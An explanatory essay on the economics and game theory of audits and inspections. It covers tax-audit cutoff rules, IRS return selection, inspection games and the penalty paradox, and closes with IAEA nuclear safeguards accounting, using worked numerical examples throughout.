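In *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework*, Reinganum and Wilde (1985) compare random audits with a cutoff rule that audits everyone who reports less than a certain income and no one else. They find that the best cutoff rule always does at least as well as random audits. When taxes and fines are fixed sums, it is also the cheapest way to get people to report truthfully. Later versions of the rule audit only a share of the low reports, just large enough to remove the financial gain from underreporting.

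For example, suppose 1,000 risk-neutral plumbers file returns. Of these, 400 earn 100 each and 600 earn 40 each. At a tax rate of 30%, the high earners owe 30 each and the low earners owe 12. Each audit costs 4.5 and detects all unreported income, and the penalty is 75% of the evaded tax. A high earner who reports 40 saves 18 in tax. If the authority audits him, he owes the 18 plus a penalty of 13.5, for a total of 31.5. He therefore reports honestly if the authority audits at least 18/31.5, or 57%, of the returns that report 40.

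Nobody who earns less than 100 would report 100, so the authority doesn't need to audit those returns. It announces that it will audit 57% of the returns that report 40, and all 400 high earners report honestly. Only the 600 people who really earn 40 then report it, so the authority's 343 audits find no evasion.

These audits are meant to deter high earners from underreporting their income. They look like a waste of money, according to Caltech's article, because the authority audits only people who had no reason to lie. But if the authority stopped auditing, all 400 high earners would report 40, and it would lose 7,200 in tax to save 1,543 in costs.

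The table compares four policies. The last row applies when the authority cannot commit to its plan.

| Policy | Audits | False returns | Revenue after audit costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0 | 400 | 12,000 |
| 57% of all returns | 571 | 0 | 16,629 |
| 57% of low reports, announced in advance | 343 | 0 | 17,657 |
| Low reports, without commitment | 400 | 100 | 17,400 |

Auditing all returns at the same rate also makes everyone report honestly, but the authority then audits 229 people who have already declared a high income.

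With many income levels and a small budget, the authority has to set the cutoff below the highest incomes. Suppose incomes are spread evenly between 20 and 40, and the authority can audit 20% of returns. If the penalty is twice the evaded tax, the deterrence threshold is one-third. The authority can audit a third of reports below 32, so people who earn less than 32 tell the truth. Everyone who earns more reports exactly 32 and never faces an audit.

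The rule favours the rich, since someone who earns 40 can safely hide 8. But random audits would do worse. If the authority spread its audits evenly, everyone would face a 20% chance of an audit, which is below the threshold, and would report 20. At a tax rate of 30%, the authority would collect an average of 7.8 per return, including penalties, compared with 8.5 under the cutoff rule. The authority can reduce the advantage for high earners by setting separate cutoffs for different occupations, because an income that is normal for a plumber may be suspiciously low for a surgeon.

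These examples set the audit rate exactly at the threshold, where cheating and honesty are equally profitable, and assume that people then choose honesty. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, assume instead that people with several equally good choices pick the one that is worst for the authority.

One of their examples can be read as describing a benefits office. Half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. Someone who falsely claims 2 pays 4 if the office audits him, so the threshold is 25%. An audit costs the office 1. The office values an honest small claim at 3, an honest large claim at 4 and a false claim at 0.

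If the office audits slightly more than 25% of the large claims, everyone is honest and the office's average net benefit is almost 1.88 per applicant. At exactly 25%, everyone entitled to 1 may claim 2 instead, and the average falls to 0.25. Auditing 26% avoids this risk and costs the office almost nothing extra. No rate is best, because the office can always do slightly better by moving closer to 25% without reaching it.

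Das and colleagues find that, for any number of claim sizes, a nearly optimal policy ignores the smallest claims and audits each larger claim just often enough that no one can gain more than a set amount by lying. Under certain assumptions, the office also gains nothing from adjusting its audit rates to the mix of claims it receives. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) recommends "targeted random audits" in a related model where the authority can audit only a fixed number of people, again with a cutoff based on what people report.

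### When the authority can change its mind

The cutoff rule works only if the authority carries out the audits it announced. Once the 600 true reports of 40 have arrived, the authority knows that each audit will cost 4.5 and bring in nothing. McCubbin (2004), in *Optimal Tax Enforcement*, a review from the US Treasury, warns that this gives the authority a reason to abandon the plan. If taxpayers expect this, the high earners will stop reporting honestly.

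*The Tax Compliance Game* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1986) models an authority that sees the returns before deciding whom to audit and wants to maximize revenue after audit costs. In the example, an audit of a false return brings in 31.5 and any audit costs 4.5, so auditing low reports pays only if at least one in seven is false. If fewer were false, the authority would stop auditing and more people would cheat, while if more were false, it would audit every low report and nobody would cheat.

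The balance is reached when exactly one in seven low reports is false, which means that 100 of the 400 high earners report 40. The authority audits 57% of the 700 low reports and catches 57 of the 100 evaders. There is more evasion than under the announced plan, even though the authority carries out 57 more audits. Revenue falls by only about 1.5%, because the money collected from the evaders it catches covers the cost of the audits. This version is also more realistic in one respect, since real audits do find evasion.

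In the model, if half of the high earners are honest by habit, there are still 100 false returns, because the authority would stop auditing if there were fewer. The other 200 high earners cheat twice as often. If an audit costs 6.3 instead of 4.5, the authority carries out more audits, because the number of evaders rises to 150 and the authority audits 57% of a larger number of low reports.

Graetz and colleagues warn against basing policy on such results. The result about honest taxpayers assumes the tax authority can respond to more evasion with more audits, but the IRS has a limited budget. In the example, habitual honesty does reduce evasion once fewer than 100 high earners are willing to cheat. Auditing then never pays, so all of them cheat, but they file fewer than 100 false returns.

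### How the IRS chooses returns

The IRS combines several methods. According to the Caltech article, in the 1980s the IRS compared returns with employers' reports, audited a random sample and used the results to decide which other returns to audit. The comparison with employers' reports comes closest to a commitment, because everybody knows the computer will flag a missing wage.

Every two or three years, the IRS audited about 50,000 randomly chosen returns line by line. Louis Wilde, one of the economists behind the cutoff rule, called them "the horror-show audits", in which people who said they were married had to produce a marriage certificate. The IRS used the results to build a secret formula that scored all other returns by how likely an audit was to change them substantially. Audits of high-scoring returns were narrower and might cover only a single line.

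The IRS still uses this basic system. Its National Research Program replaced the old random audits, starting with about 45,000 returns for 2001. From 2006 it audited around 14,000 returns a year. The audits are less intrusive than the old ones because the IRS first checks what it can from its own records.

Random audits are necessary because targeted ones give a biased sample of evasion. If the formula used to select returns ignores a new kind of evasion, auditors rarely open the returns that use it, and the IRS never learns that the formula is wrong. If one return in 1,000 used a new scheme, a random sample of 14,000 would include about 14 examples. This helps only if auditors recognise the scheme, and they often failed to recognise evasion through offshore accounts.

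In the cutoff models, taxpayers know the rule, but the IRS keeps its formula secret. Tan and Yim (2011) note that the agency publishes broad figures, such as audit rates by income class, but resists demands to explain which circumstances make an audit more likely. Secrecy makes the formula harder to game. But a shopkeeper who does not know that a low profit margin attracts auditors has no particular reason to report a higher one, so a secret formula can deter only through a more general fear of audits.

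Machine learning can predict errors better than the older formulas, but the results depend on what the IRS uses it to predict. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), by Emily Black and co-authors, tested several methods on data from the IRS's random audits. When more flexible models predicted which returns were likely to contain an error, audits shifted from high earners to people with middle incomes. Predicting how much tax was missing shifted audits back towards high earners and brought in more revenue.

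How the IRS chooses returns to audit also affects racial groups differently. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Hadi Elzayn and co-authors found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers' 2014 returns at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers' returns. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. Most of the gap came from racial differences in audit rates among people who claimed the tax credit for low-paid workers.

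Elzayn and co-authors then used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing returns. Selecting those with the most unpaid tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. Their rates did tend to be higher when the aim was to avoid audits that find nothing, or to find wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax. A formula that never uses race can therefore produce a racial gap. In 2023 the head of the IRS told Congress that the agency's initial research also suggested it audited Black taxpayers at higher rates than their share of the population would imply.

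The IRS conducts most audits of this credit by mail, which makes them cheap. But Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, find that mail audits sometimes reduce people's later compliance, while face-to-face audits generally improve it. An authority that selects audits only by how much each recovers for its cost may therefore choose too many cheap ones.

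In 2023 the IRS announced that it had used machine learning to help choose 75 of the country's largest partnerships for audit. Their assets averaged more than $10 billion. Better selection is useful only if there are auditors to examine the chosen returns, and audits of partnerships have since fallen sharply.

### What happens when people know the rule?

Spain's tax authority has a special unit for large companies, with more resources and better-qualified auditors. The unit supervises firms whose annual revenue exceeds €6 million. Miguel Almunia and David Lopez-Rodriguez found in *Under the Radar* (2018) that unusually many firms reported revenue just below this threshold. On average, these firms had reduced their reported revenue by about 1.6%, or slightly less than €100,000.

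A firm could stay under the limit by selling less or by misreporting its sales, and the expenses these firms reported suggested that they were mainly misreporting. More firms stayed below the limit in industries where sales leave a clear paper trail. This fits Pomeranz's findings in Chile, since a firm that sells to other businesses has more to fear from auditors who have time to compare receipts.

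The cutoff models also predict that everyone who earns more than the cutoff will report just enough income to avoid an audit. Spain could reduce the incentive to underreport by making supervision increase gradually with revenue. For example, it could assign firms to the unit at random, with the share assigned rising between €4 million and €8 million of revenue. A firm with revenue of €6.1 million would then gain very little by reporting €5.9 million.

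Predictable timing causes the same problem. Under the US Clean Air Act, many air pollution monitors operate only one day in six, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), Eric Zou used satellite data and found about 1.6% more particle pollution on days when the monitors were off. Differences between weekdays and weekends cannot explain this gap, because a six-day schedule moves through every day of the week. The gap also disappeared after a monitor closed.

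The 1.6% difference is small, but it was larger when pollution was high and an area was at risk of violating the standard. Cities were also about 10% more likely to issue air quality warnings on monitored days. Zou takes this as a sign that local governments were helping to reduce pollution on those days.

Monitoring one day in six is a high audit rate, about 17%, but a known schedule leaves no chance of detection on the other five days. If the agency chose the days at random and kept them secret, any day could be monitored, with no increase in the number of measurements. The agency would also estimate average pollution more accurately.

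### What random audits add

Random audits of tax returns are too rare to deter many people directly. In a year with 163 million individual returns, 14,000 random audits give each taxpayer about a one in 12,000 chance of being selected. Even someone who overestimated this chance a hundredfold would put it below 1%. The main benefit of these audits is information about returns that nobody suspects.

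In the example with 100,000 taxpayers, the authority could use 900 of its audits on flagged returns and 100 on a random sample. It would find about 550 evaders instead of 600, but about seven of them would be evaders the formula had missed. If several of these seven used the same trick, the authority could improve the formula for the following year. A purely targeted programme would have no way to learn about this group.

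The direct threat matters more when there are fewer things to check. An inspector who oversees 300 factories and can visit 60 a year might choose 30 for specific reasons and the rest at random. Even a factory that never looks suspicious would have about a one-in-nine chance of a visit each year. If a visit always uncovers a violation, that chance would deter a risk-neutral owner whose loss from being caught is more than eight times the gain from violating.

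An authority can also combine the two methods in a single draw by giving every return some chance of an audit and suspicious returns a higher chance. To estimate total evasion, it then weights each result in inverse proportion to that return's chance of selection, so a suspicious return that was ten times as likely to be drawn as an ordinary one counts a tenth as much.

Peter Henderson and co-authors, working with the IRS, tested a version of this approach on past random audits in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2023). The approach found about as much unpaid tax as methods that targeted only the most suspicious returns, and it also gave an unbiased estimate of total evasion. Because the returns had already been filed, the test could not show whether taxpayers would have reported more if they had known about the new method.

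## What changes when the inspector is a player too?

The deterrence threshold describes how an inspected party responds to a given detection probability, but not where that probability comes from. Becker treats it as a policy that the authority chooses and sticks to. Real inspectors have their own costs and aims, and they may work less hard when they expect to find nothing. The tax authority that could not commit to its audit plan had this problem.

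An inspection game is a model in which the inspector and the inspected party each choose based on what they expect the other to do. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the aim as finding the best inspection scheme, ideally one that leads the inspected party to obey the rules.

### A game with no stable choice

Suppose a factory can save 10 in any week by dumping its waste in a river, but if an inspector catches it, it ends up 90 worse off than if it had complied. With a gain g of 10 and a loss F of 90, the deterrence threshold is 10/(10 + 90), or 10%.

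A visit costs the inspectorate 1. If it misses the dumping, it later spends 30 on cleaning the river, but if it catches the factory in time, it spends only 10, so catching a violation saves it 20. For now, we assume that a visit always reveals dumping, so the detection probability equals the inspection rate. The table lists the factory's result first and the inspectorate's second.

| | Inspectorate visits | Inspectorate stays away |
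|---|---|---|
| Factory dumps | −90, −11 | 10, −30 |
| Factory complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

In every cell, one side wishes it had done something else. If the factory complies, the inspectorate would rather save the cost of a visit. If the inspectorate stays away, the factory would rather dump. If the factory dumps, the inspectorate would rather visit, and if the inspectorate visits, the factory would rather comply, so the cycle repeats.

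The only stable outcome is for both sides to choose at random, which is called playing mixed strategies. The inspectorate has to visit in 10% of weeks, the deterrence threshold, so the factory does equally well whether or not it dumps. The factory has to dump in 5% of weeks. A visit then has a 5% chance of bringing in 20, which exactly covers its cost of 1, so the inspectorate gains nothing on average by visiting or staying away. Neither side can do better by changing its own probability, which makes this a Nash equilibrium.

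In general, the inspection rate is g/(g + F), and the violation rate is the cost of an inspection divided by the value of catching a violation. Each side's behaviour depends only on the other side's payoffs. Agarwal and colleagues set up a related game between a language model that solves problems and one that audits the solutions.

This equilibrium doesn't require anyone to choose at random. There could be many factories, of which 5% dump in any given week. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, also shows that the two sides do not need to know each other's payoffs or plan ahead. If each side keeps switching to whichever action has recently given it better results, the equilibrium is the same.

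### The penalty paradox

If the government doubles F to 180, the factory is indifferent when the inspectorate visits in 10/190 of weeks, so the inspection rate falls to about 5.3%. The factory still dumps in 5% of weeks, because a visit still costs 1 and a catch is still worth 20.

At first, the higher penalty deters dumping. But the inspectorate then notices that it is finding less and makes fewer visits, so the factory goes back to dumping. The inspectorate's average loss is 1.5 a week both before and after the change, because it spends less on visits but misses more of the dumping.

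Tsebelis used this result to attack Becker's approach. He says it commits the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", named after the castaway who believed he was alone on his island until he found a footprint. The chance of rain is the same whether or not someone takes an umbrella, but a driver deciding whether to speed cannot treat the chance of meeting the police as fixed, because the police respond to how many people speed.

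Rewards for good behaviour have the same problem. If the government pays the factory 5 for disposing of its waste properly, the inspection rate falls to 5% and dumping stays at 5%. To reduce violations, the government has to change the inspectorate's incentives instead. Halving the cost of a visit halves dumping to 2.5% and leaves the inspection rate at 10%. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the "strategic incentive effect", meaning that each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour.

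Tsebelis had only indirect evidence from real enforcement. He cites Daniel Nagin's 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found the research too weak to confirm that penalties deter crime. The paradox would explain the lack of a clear effect, but so would poor data or impatient offenders. Evidence that inspections fall when penalties rise would support the paradox more directly.

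### Objections to the paradox

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showed that the result fails if the policymaker moves first. Even when both sides move at once, it holds only for a discrete set of choices and sufficiently small changes in payoffs.

A large enough change can end the cycle. If the government pays the factory more than 10 for proper disposal, the factory does better not to dump even when nobody is watching.

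A version of the example with many factories shows why discrete choices matter. In this version, the inspectorate chooses how many factories to visit, and each additional visit costs more than the last because the inspectors have to work overtime. The last visit costs 1 when the inspection rate is 10%, and its cost is proportional to the rate. Doubling F still reduces the rate to 5.3%, but the last visit now costs only 0.53. That visit is worth its cost when 2.6% of factories dump, so the higher penalty cuts dumping by almost half.

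Another objection is that police and public meet repeatedly. William Bianco made this point in an exchange with Tsebelis and Peter Ordeshook, *Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?* (1990). An inspectorate that expects to deal with the same factories for years may keep up its reputation for checking by making visits that do not pay for themselves that week. The two sides might also make a deal in which the factory complies and the inspectorate stops visiting. That would save the inspectorate 1.5 a week, but if the factory broke the deal, the inspectorate would not find out until the river needed cleaning.

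The paradox also requires inspectors to adjust faster than the penalty changes. Traffic police can move to another road the same afternoon, but a tax authority whose budget and staff are fixed for the year is less free to respond. A higher penalty may therefore deter evasion for some time before the number of audits falls.

### Testing the paradox in the laboratory

Researchers can set the penalty in an experiment and watch both sides respond. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, introduced a laboratory design to do this. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, report two experiments with 196 participants at the University of Leipzig.

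Participants first earned money in a knowledge quiz, so a thief would be taking what someone else had worked for. The computer then made half of them inspectors and put everyone into groups of four, which it reshuffled each round. Two people in each group could steal from each other, and each had their own inspector. With each theft, the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Inspectors gave up 5 points to inspect and received 10 if they caught a theft.

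The fine was 6 points in half of the 30 rounds and 25 in the other half. One experiment started with the low fine and the other with the high one, to separate the effect of the fine from the effect of practice. A caught thief kept the 5 points but paid the fine, so F was 1 with the low fine and 20 with the high one, and the threshold was 83% and 20% respectively.

The paradox predicts that half of the participants will steal, regardless of the size of the fine. Each observed range in the table covers the middle half of the round averages in that experiment.

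| Fine | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 54–72% | 83% | 48–64% |
| 25 | 50% | 33–52% | 20% | 31–56% |

The higher fine reduced inspections, an effect that Tsebelis would expect and that Becker's model does not consider. But it also reduced theft, and that effect was stronger. Participants seem to have responded to their own payoffs as well as to the other side's behavior.

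Neither side responded nearly as sharply as the theory requires. With a fine of 6, a theft earned 1 to 2 points on average at the observed inspection rates, yet about a third of the participants did not steal. With a fine of 25, a theft lost about 3 to 9 points on average, and many people stole anyway.

Rauhut and Junker simulated players whose decisions mixed calculation with chance in varying proportions. When the players only calculated, theft and inspection swung widely around the predicted averages, and the fine had no lasting effect on theft. When chance made up about half of each decision, the simulation came close to the results from real people. They conclude that punishment deters because people are not rational enough to play the equilibrium.

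That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The random part of the simulation pulls all the rates towards 50%, and Rauhut and Junker acknowledge that their results depend on the kind of randomness they chose. Participants also had only 15 rounds at each fine, which may have been too few to learn how the other side would respond.

Who receives the fine also matters. If the inspectorate in the factory example kept the extra 90 when F doubled, it would gain 110 from a catch instead of 20, and dumping would fall to about 0.9%. If it instead had to pay a bonus of 1 to every honest factory it visited, it would be more reluctant to visit, and dumping would rise to 9.5%.

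Nosenzo, Offerman, Sefton and van der Veen tested predictions of this kind experimentally in *Encouraging Compliance* (2014). Standard theory implied that fines would reduce violations and that bonuses for compliance would increase violations. Fines did deter violations, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than predicted. As in Leipzig, the theory predicted how penalties affect inspectors' incentives better than it predicted exactly how either side behaved.

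### Announcing the inspection rate

The inspectorate can avoid the paradox if it can commit to an inspection rate. Suppose it announces that it will visit in slightly more than 10% of weeks, and the factory believes it. Dumping now loses money on average, so the factory complies every week. The inspectorate makes almost the same number of visits as before, but violations fall from 5% to zero.

| Situation | Inspection rate | Violation rate | Inspectorate's loss per 1,000 weeks |
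|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment, F = 90 | 10% | 5% | 1,500 |
| No commitment, F = 180 | 5.3% | 5% | 1,500 |
| Commitment, F = 90 | just over 10% | 0% | about 100 |
| Commitment, F = 180 | just over 5.3% | 0% | about 53 |

Michael Maschler worked out this advantage for arms control in 1966. He assumed that a party indifferent between complying and violating would do what suited the inspector, and noted that otherwise the inspector could raise the inspection rate slightly. In 1991 Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir showed that the assumption isn't needed. If the inspected party violated exactly at the threshold, the inspector would announce a slightly higher rate, so only compliance can be part of a stable outcome.

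Only the inspector can commit to a strategy by announcing it in advance. As von Stengel points out, the inspected party has a legal duty to comply, so it can hardly announce that it will break the rules 5% of the time.

Becker's logic applies again when the inspector commits to an inspection rate, because the rate no longer responds to what the factory does. The factory can treat the rate as a fixed probability, and the calculation that Tsebelis calls a fallacy becomes correct. Becker's saving appears in the last two rows of the table, where doubling F halves the cost of inspection without increasing dumping.

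Tsebelis believed his result would hold if the police moved first. He argued that if they patrolled more than the equilibrium requires, people would stop speeding and the police would then want to patrol less. But moving first means committing to a patrol rate, and police who are free to patrol less have not done that. His argument gives roughly the right inspection rate for an inspector who moves first, but the wrong violation rate.

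### Paying for inspections that find nothing

A committed inspectorate visits the factory about 100 times in 1,000 weeks and never catches anything, so it faces the same temptation to stop as the tax authority whose audits found only honest returns.

If the inspectorate secretly halves its visits, it saves 50 over 1,000 weeks, and the saving is certain and immediate. The harm comes only when the factory notices and starts dumping every week, which raises the inspectorate's loss to about 29 a week.

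The factory may take a long time to notice that the inspectorate has cut its inspection rate. If the inspectorate keeps its promise to visit 10% of the time, there is a 12% chance that 20 weeks will pass without a visit. If it has cut the rate to 5%, the chance is 36%. Twenty weeks without a visit are therefore weak evidence that the rate has changed. The same uncertainty makes an honest promise hard to prove without something like von Stengel's verifiable roulette wheel. An inspectorate that inspects many factories could also publish how many visits it makes, since the number of violations it finds is a poor guide to whether it has kept its promise.

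Committing in advance also has a drawback. In *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, Leshem and Tabbach (2012) study an enforcer who can choose whether to move first, when enforcement can also repair the harm from a violation. If dead fish appear downstream, the inspectorate would rather visit at once than wait for the next random date. It could promise a minimum rate of random visits and keep some inspectors free to follow up such signs.

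An inspector who can commit may also not want to deter. Andreozzi (2004), in *Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game*, found that when the inspector moves first, stronger incentives to enforce the law lead to more violations. The factory example shows how this could happen. If the inspectorate announces a rate just below 10%, the factory dumps every week and the inspectorate catches it almost one time in ten. With a catch worth 20, this plan is much worse for the inspectorate than full compliance, because each week's dumping does 30 of harm. But if a bonus raised the value of a catch above 300, the inspectorate would prefer this plan. If most of the harm fell on other people and the inspectorate lost only 1 from each violation, any value above 10 would be enough.

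This is the opposite of what happens in the game without commitment, where violations fall when inspectors gain more from catching one. A government that pays inspectors for each violation they find therefore needs to know whether the inspectors can commit to an inspection rate in advance.

### A few inspections over many periods

Every week is the same in the factory game, but many inspectors have a fixed number of visits to spread over a year, and the inspected party can count them. A state under a treaty, for example, sees the IAEA's inspectors arrive. The mathematician Melvin Dresher analysed this problem in 1962.

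In his game, the inspector has fewer than n visits to use over n periods. The inspected party may violate once, in a period of its choice, or not at all. The inspector gets +1 if he visits in that period and so catches the violation, −1 if he misses it, and 0 if there is no violation. The inspected party gets the opposite, so F equals g and the deterrence threshold is 50%.

Take an inspector with a single visit, and let v(n) be the average result he can guarantee when n periods remain. With one period left he simply visits, the other side complies, and v(1) is 0. With more periods left, there are four possibilities in the current one:

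- He visits and the other side violates, which gives him +1.
- He stays away and the other side violates, which gives him −1.
- He visits and the other side waits. His only visit is gone, so the other side can safely violate later, which gives him −1.
- He stays away and the other side waits. The game continues with one period fewer, and is worth v(n − 1).

Let r be the chance that he visits now. If the other side violates now, he gets 2r − 1 on average. If it waits, he gets −r + (1 − r)v(n − 1). He should choose r so that the two are equal, since otherwise the other side would pick whichever is worse for him. This gives

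r = (1 + v(n − 1))/(3 + v(n − 1)),

and putting r back into 2r − 1 gives

v(n) = (v(n − 1) − 1)/(v(n − 1) + 3).

Starting from v(1) = 0, the formula gives each later value in turn.

| Periods left | Chance of visiting now | Inspector's value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| 4 | 1/5 | −3/5 |

With one visit in n periods, the value is −(n − 1)/(n + 1), which approaches −1 as n grows. More visits help the inspector a great deal. Over twelve months, the value is about −0.85 with one visit, −0.55 with three and −0.18 with six.

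The inspector has to randomize the timing of his visit because the other side would exploit any fixed date. If he always came in the second of four periods, the other side could safely violate in any other period, and his expected payoff would be −1 instead of −3/5. If he always waited until the last period, the other side would violate earlier. His best plan is to visit in each of the first three periods with probability 1/5 and in the last with probability 2/5.

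Even a random visit stops deterring violations once the inspected party knows it has happened. If the inspected party could not tell whether the inspector had already come, it could not wait for the visit and then violate safely, and the value of the four-period game to the inspector would be −1/2 instead of −3/5.

### Violations that build on each other

Dresher's recursion seems to work only if the inspector knows what happened in the periods he missed. That knowledge doesn't matter when only one violation is possible, because if it has already happened, nothing he does can change the result, so he may as well act as if it hasn't. But a party may steal nuclear material several times, and the last theft, which completes the amount needed for a bomb, may be worth more than all the others.

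Von Stengel extended the game to several violations with different rewards. He found that the inspector's best plan depends only on how many periods and visits remain, not on how many violations the other side intends or has already committed. An inspector can therefore follow the best plan without knowing about past violations. This result requires the penalty for each violation to be proportional to its reward. Otherwise, the best plan would depend on information the inspector does not have.

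He also studied a version of this game in which the inspector commits to a random plan. The other side then complies as long as any visits remain and violates once they have run out. Commitment therefore prevents every violation that the inspector could have caught.

A heavier penalty does not fully solve this problem. Suppose F is nine times g, so the threshold is only 10%, and the inspector has one visit for four periods. He does best to save the visit for the last period with probability 10/13. The other 3/13 of the time (23%), he visits earlier and the other side violates after he leaves.

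Now suppose the inspector drops the quota and visits in each period with a chance of slightly over 10%, regardless of past visits. The other side never has a safe period, so it always complies. He needs only about 0.4 visits on average instead of one, although in about 5% of cases he has to make two or more. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set such an inspection frequency, with a public randomisation device, instead of a fixed number of visits.

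### False alarms

The discussion so far has assumed that every inspection gives a clear result. But many real inspections produce a measurement that can be high by chance, so the inspector also has to decide how high a reading must be to count as a violation. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) therefore treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, in which a researcher weighs the risk of a false alarm against the risk of missing a real effect.

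Suppose inspectors measure the pollution below the factory. The reading varies around its normal level with a standard deviation of 1, and a week's dumping raises it by 2 on average. If the reading is above the alarm level, the factory pays 100, even if it hasn't dumped anything. As in the earlier formula for mistaken convictions, the fine deters dumping only to the extent that dumping makes an alarm more likely. With g still at 10, the inspection rate has to be at least 10% divided by the difference between the chances of an alarm with and without dumping.

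| Alarm level above normal | Alarm if honest | Alarm if dumping | Inspection rate needed | Honest factories charged, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 98% | 21% | 105 |
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 15% | 23 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 21% | 5 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 16% | 64% | 1 |

An alarm level of 1 requires the fewest visits. Raising it to 2 requires over 40% more visits but cuts the number of honest factories charged by about four-fifths. The better choice depends on how much society dislikes punishing the innocent compared with the cost of a visit.

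In an inspection game, the violator chooses the size of the effect that the test has to detect, whereas in an ordinary statistical test that size does not depend on the test. If the factory dumps only a quarter as much, it gains 2.5 and raises the reading by 0.5. At an alarm level of 1, the inspectorate then needs an inspection rate of about 17% to deter the factory, instead of 15%. A rate that prevents large violations can therefore leave small ones profitable, at least if the charge stays the same.

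Checking again before charging anyone can help more than moving the alarm level. Suppose the inspectors use an alarm level of 1, but take a second measurement after every alarm and charge the factory only if both readings are too high. The chance of being charged after a visit falls from 16% to 2.5% for an honest factory and from 84% to 71% for a dumper. The difference between the two is still 68 percentage points, so the inspection rate can stay at 15%, while the number of honest factories charged falls from 23 to about 4 per 1,000. This works only if the errors in the two measurements are independent, which they would not be if both readings came from the same faulty meter.

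False alarms also make it harder to keep a commitment. If 5% of factories dump and the alarm level is 2, slightly more than half the alarms from a single measurement are genuine, but if the announced inspections deter everyone, all the alarms are false. The inspectorate then has good reason to dismiss each one, but if the factories learn that it does, they can start dumping again.

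## How does the IAEA decide what to check and when?

The IAEA has to decide how often to visit a facility, what amount of missing nuclear material is significant, which containers to measure, and how to look for plants that a state has kept secret.

The IAEA starts from INFCIRC/153, the 1972 document that sets out the standard agreement between the agency and states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. Under paragraph 28, inspectors should detect the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in good time and deter diversion through the risk of early detection. Diversion includes removing material "for purposes unknown". An article in the IAEA *Bulletin* explains that inspectors therefore don't have to show that missing material went into a weapon.

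People at the IAEA have disagreed about how much deterrence matters. An older IAEA guide compares the agency to an international auditor whose main job is to reassure states about each other, and says deterrence is relevant in very few cases, if any. An IAEA article reports a complaint that timely detection and deterrence had overshadowed the basic promise states make in the first paragraph of INFCIRC/153.

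The IAEA (2022) still lists deterrence as an objective in its *Safeguards Glossary*. It says deterrence essentially can't be quantified, but expects it to rise with the ability to detect violations. The IAEA therefore plans around the detection probability p instead of estimating a state's gain g or loss F. It also has little influence over F, because it can report a violation to the UN Security Council but other governments decide how to respond.

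### How much material, and how soon?

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. In its glossary, the IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
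| Plutonium oxide and other unirradiated compounds | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months |

Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction most easily. It makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share to as much as about 5% for most reactor fuel, and uranium is classed as highly enriched when the share is 20% or more. The conversion times are based on the assumption that the state has already built and tested everything it needs, including the non-nuclear parts of the weapon.

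The IAEA bases its timeliness goals on how long a state would need to turn each material into weapon parts. Traditionally, inspectors aimed to detect a sudden diversion within one month for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel, and a year for low enriched and natural uranium. Because converting metal takes only 7 to 10 days, a fully prepared state could finish its weapon parts before inspectors returned a month later.

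A state could also take a significant quantity a little at a time. The IAEA calls this protracted diversion and looks for it mainly in the yearly accounts. It uses inspections during the year to look for abrupt diversion.

### Balancing the books

States keep accounts of their nuclear material, and the IAEA checks them. The operator divides each plant into areas and records everything that enters or leaves each one. About once a year, the operator measures what is there. The unexplained difference, which the IAEA calls material unaccounted for, is

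(opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock.

If a plant starts with 500 kg, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If the operator measures 518 kg, the unexplained difference is 2 kg.

At a power reactor, where inspectors can count whole fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero. Plants that handle powder, liquid or gas almost never get exactly zero, because every measurement has an error and some material stays in pipes and filters. The glossary lists the expected error, as a standard deviation, as 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.3% for making uranium fuel and 1% for plutonium reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent fuel.

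A 1% error amounts to more plutonium at a larger plant. At a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, the expected error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. To limit false alarms to 1% of years in which no plutonium is taken, the IAEA has to set the alarm threshold at 186 kg. A theft of 8 kg then raises the chance of an alarm from 1% to only 1.3%. The chance reaches 90% only if the state takes about 290 kg.

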